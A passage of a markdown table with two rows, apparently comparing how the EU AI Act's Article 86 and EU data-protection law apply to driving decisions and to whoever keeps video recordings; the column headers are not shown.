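| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | No | Not for driving decisions | No |
| EU data-protection law | No | No | No | No | Whoever keeps the video |
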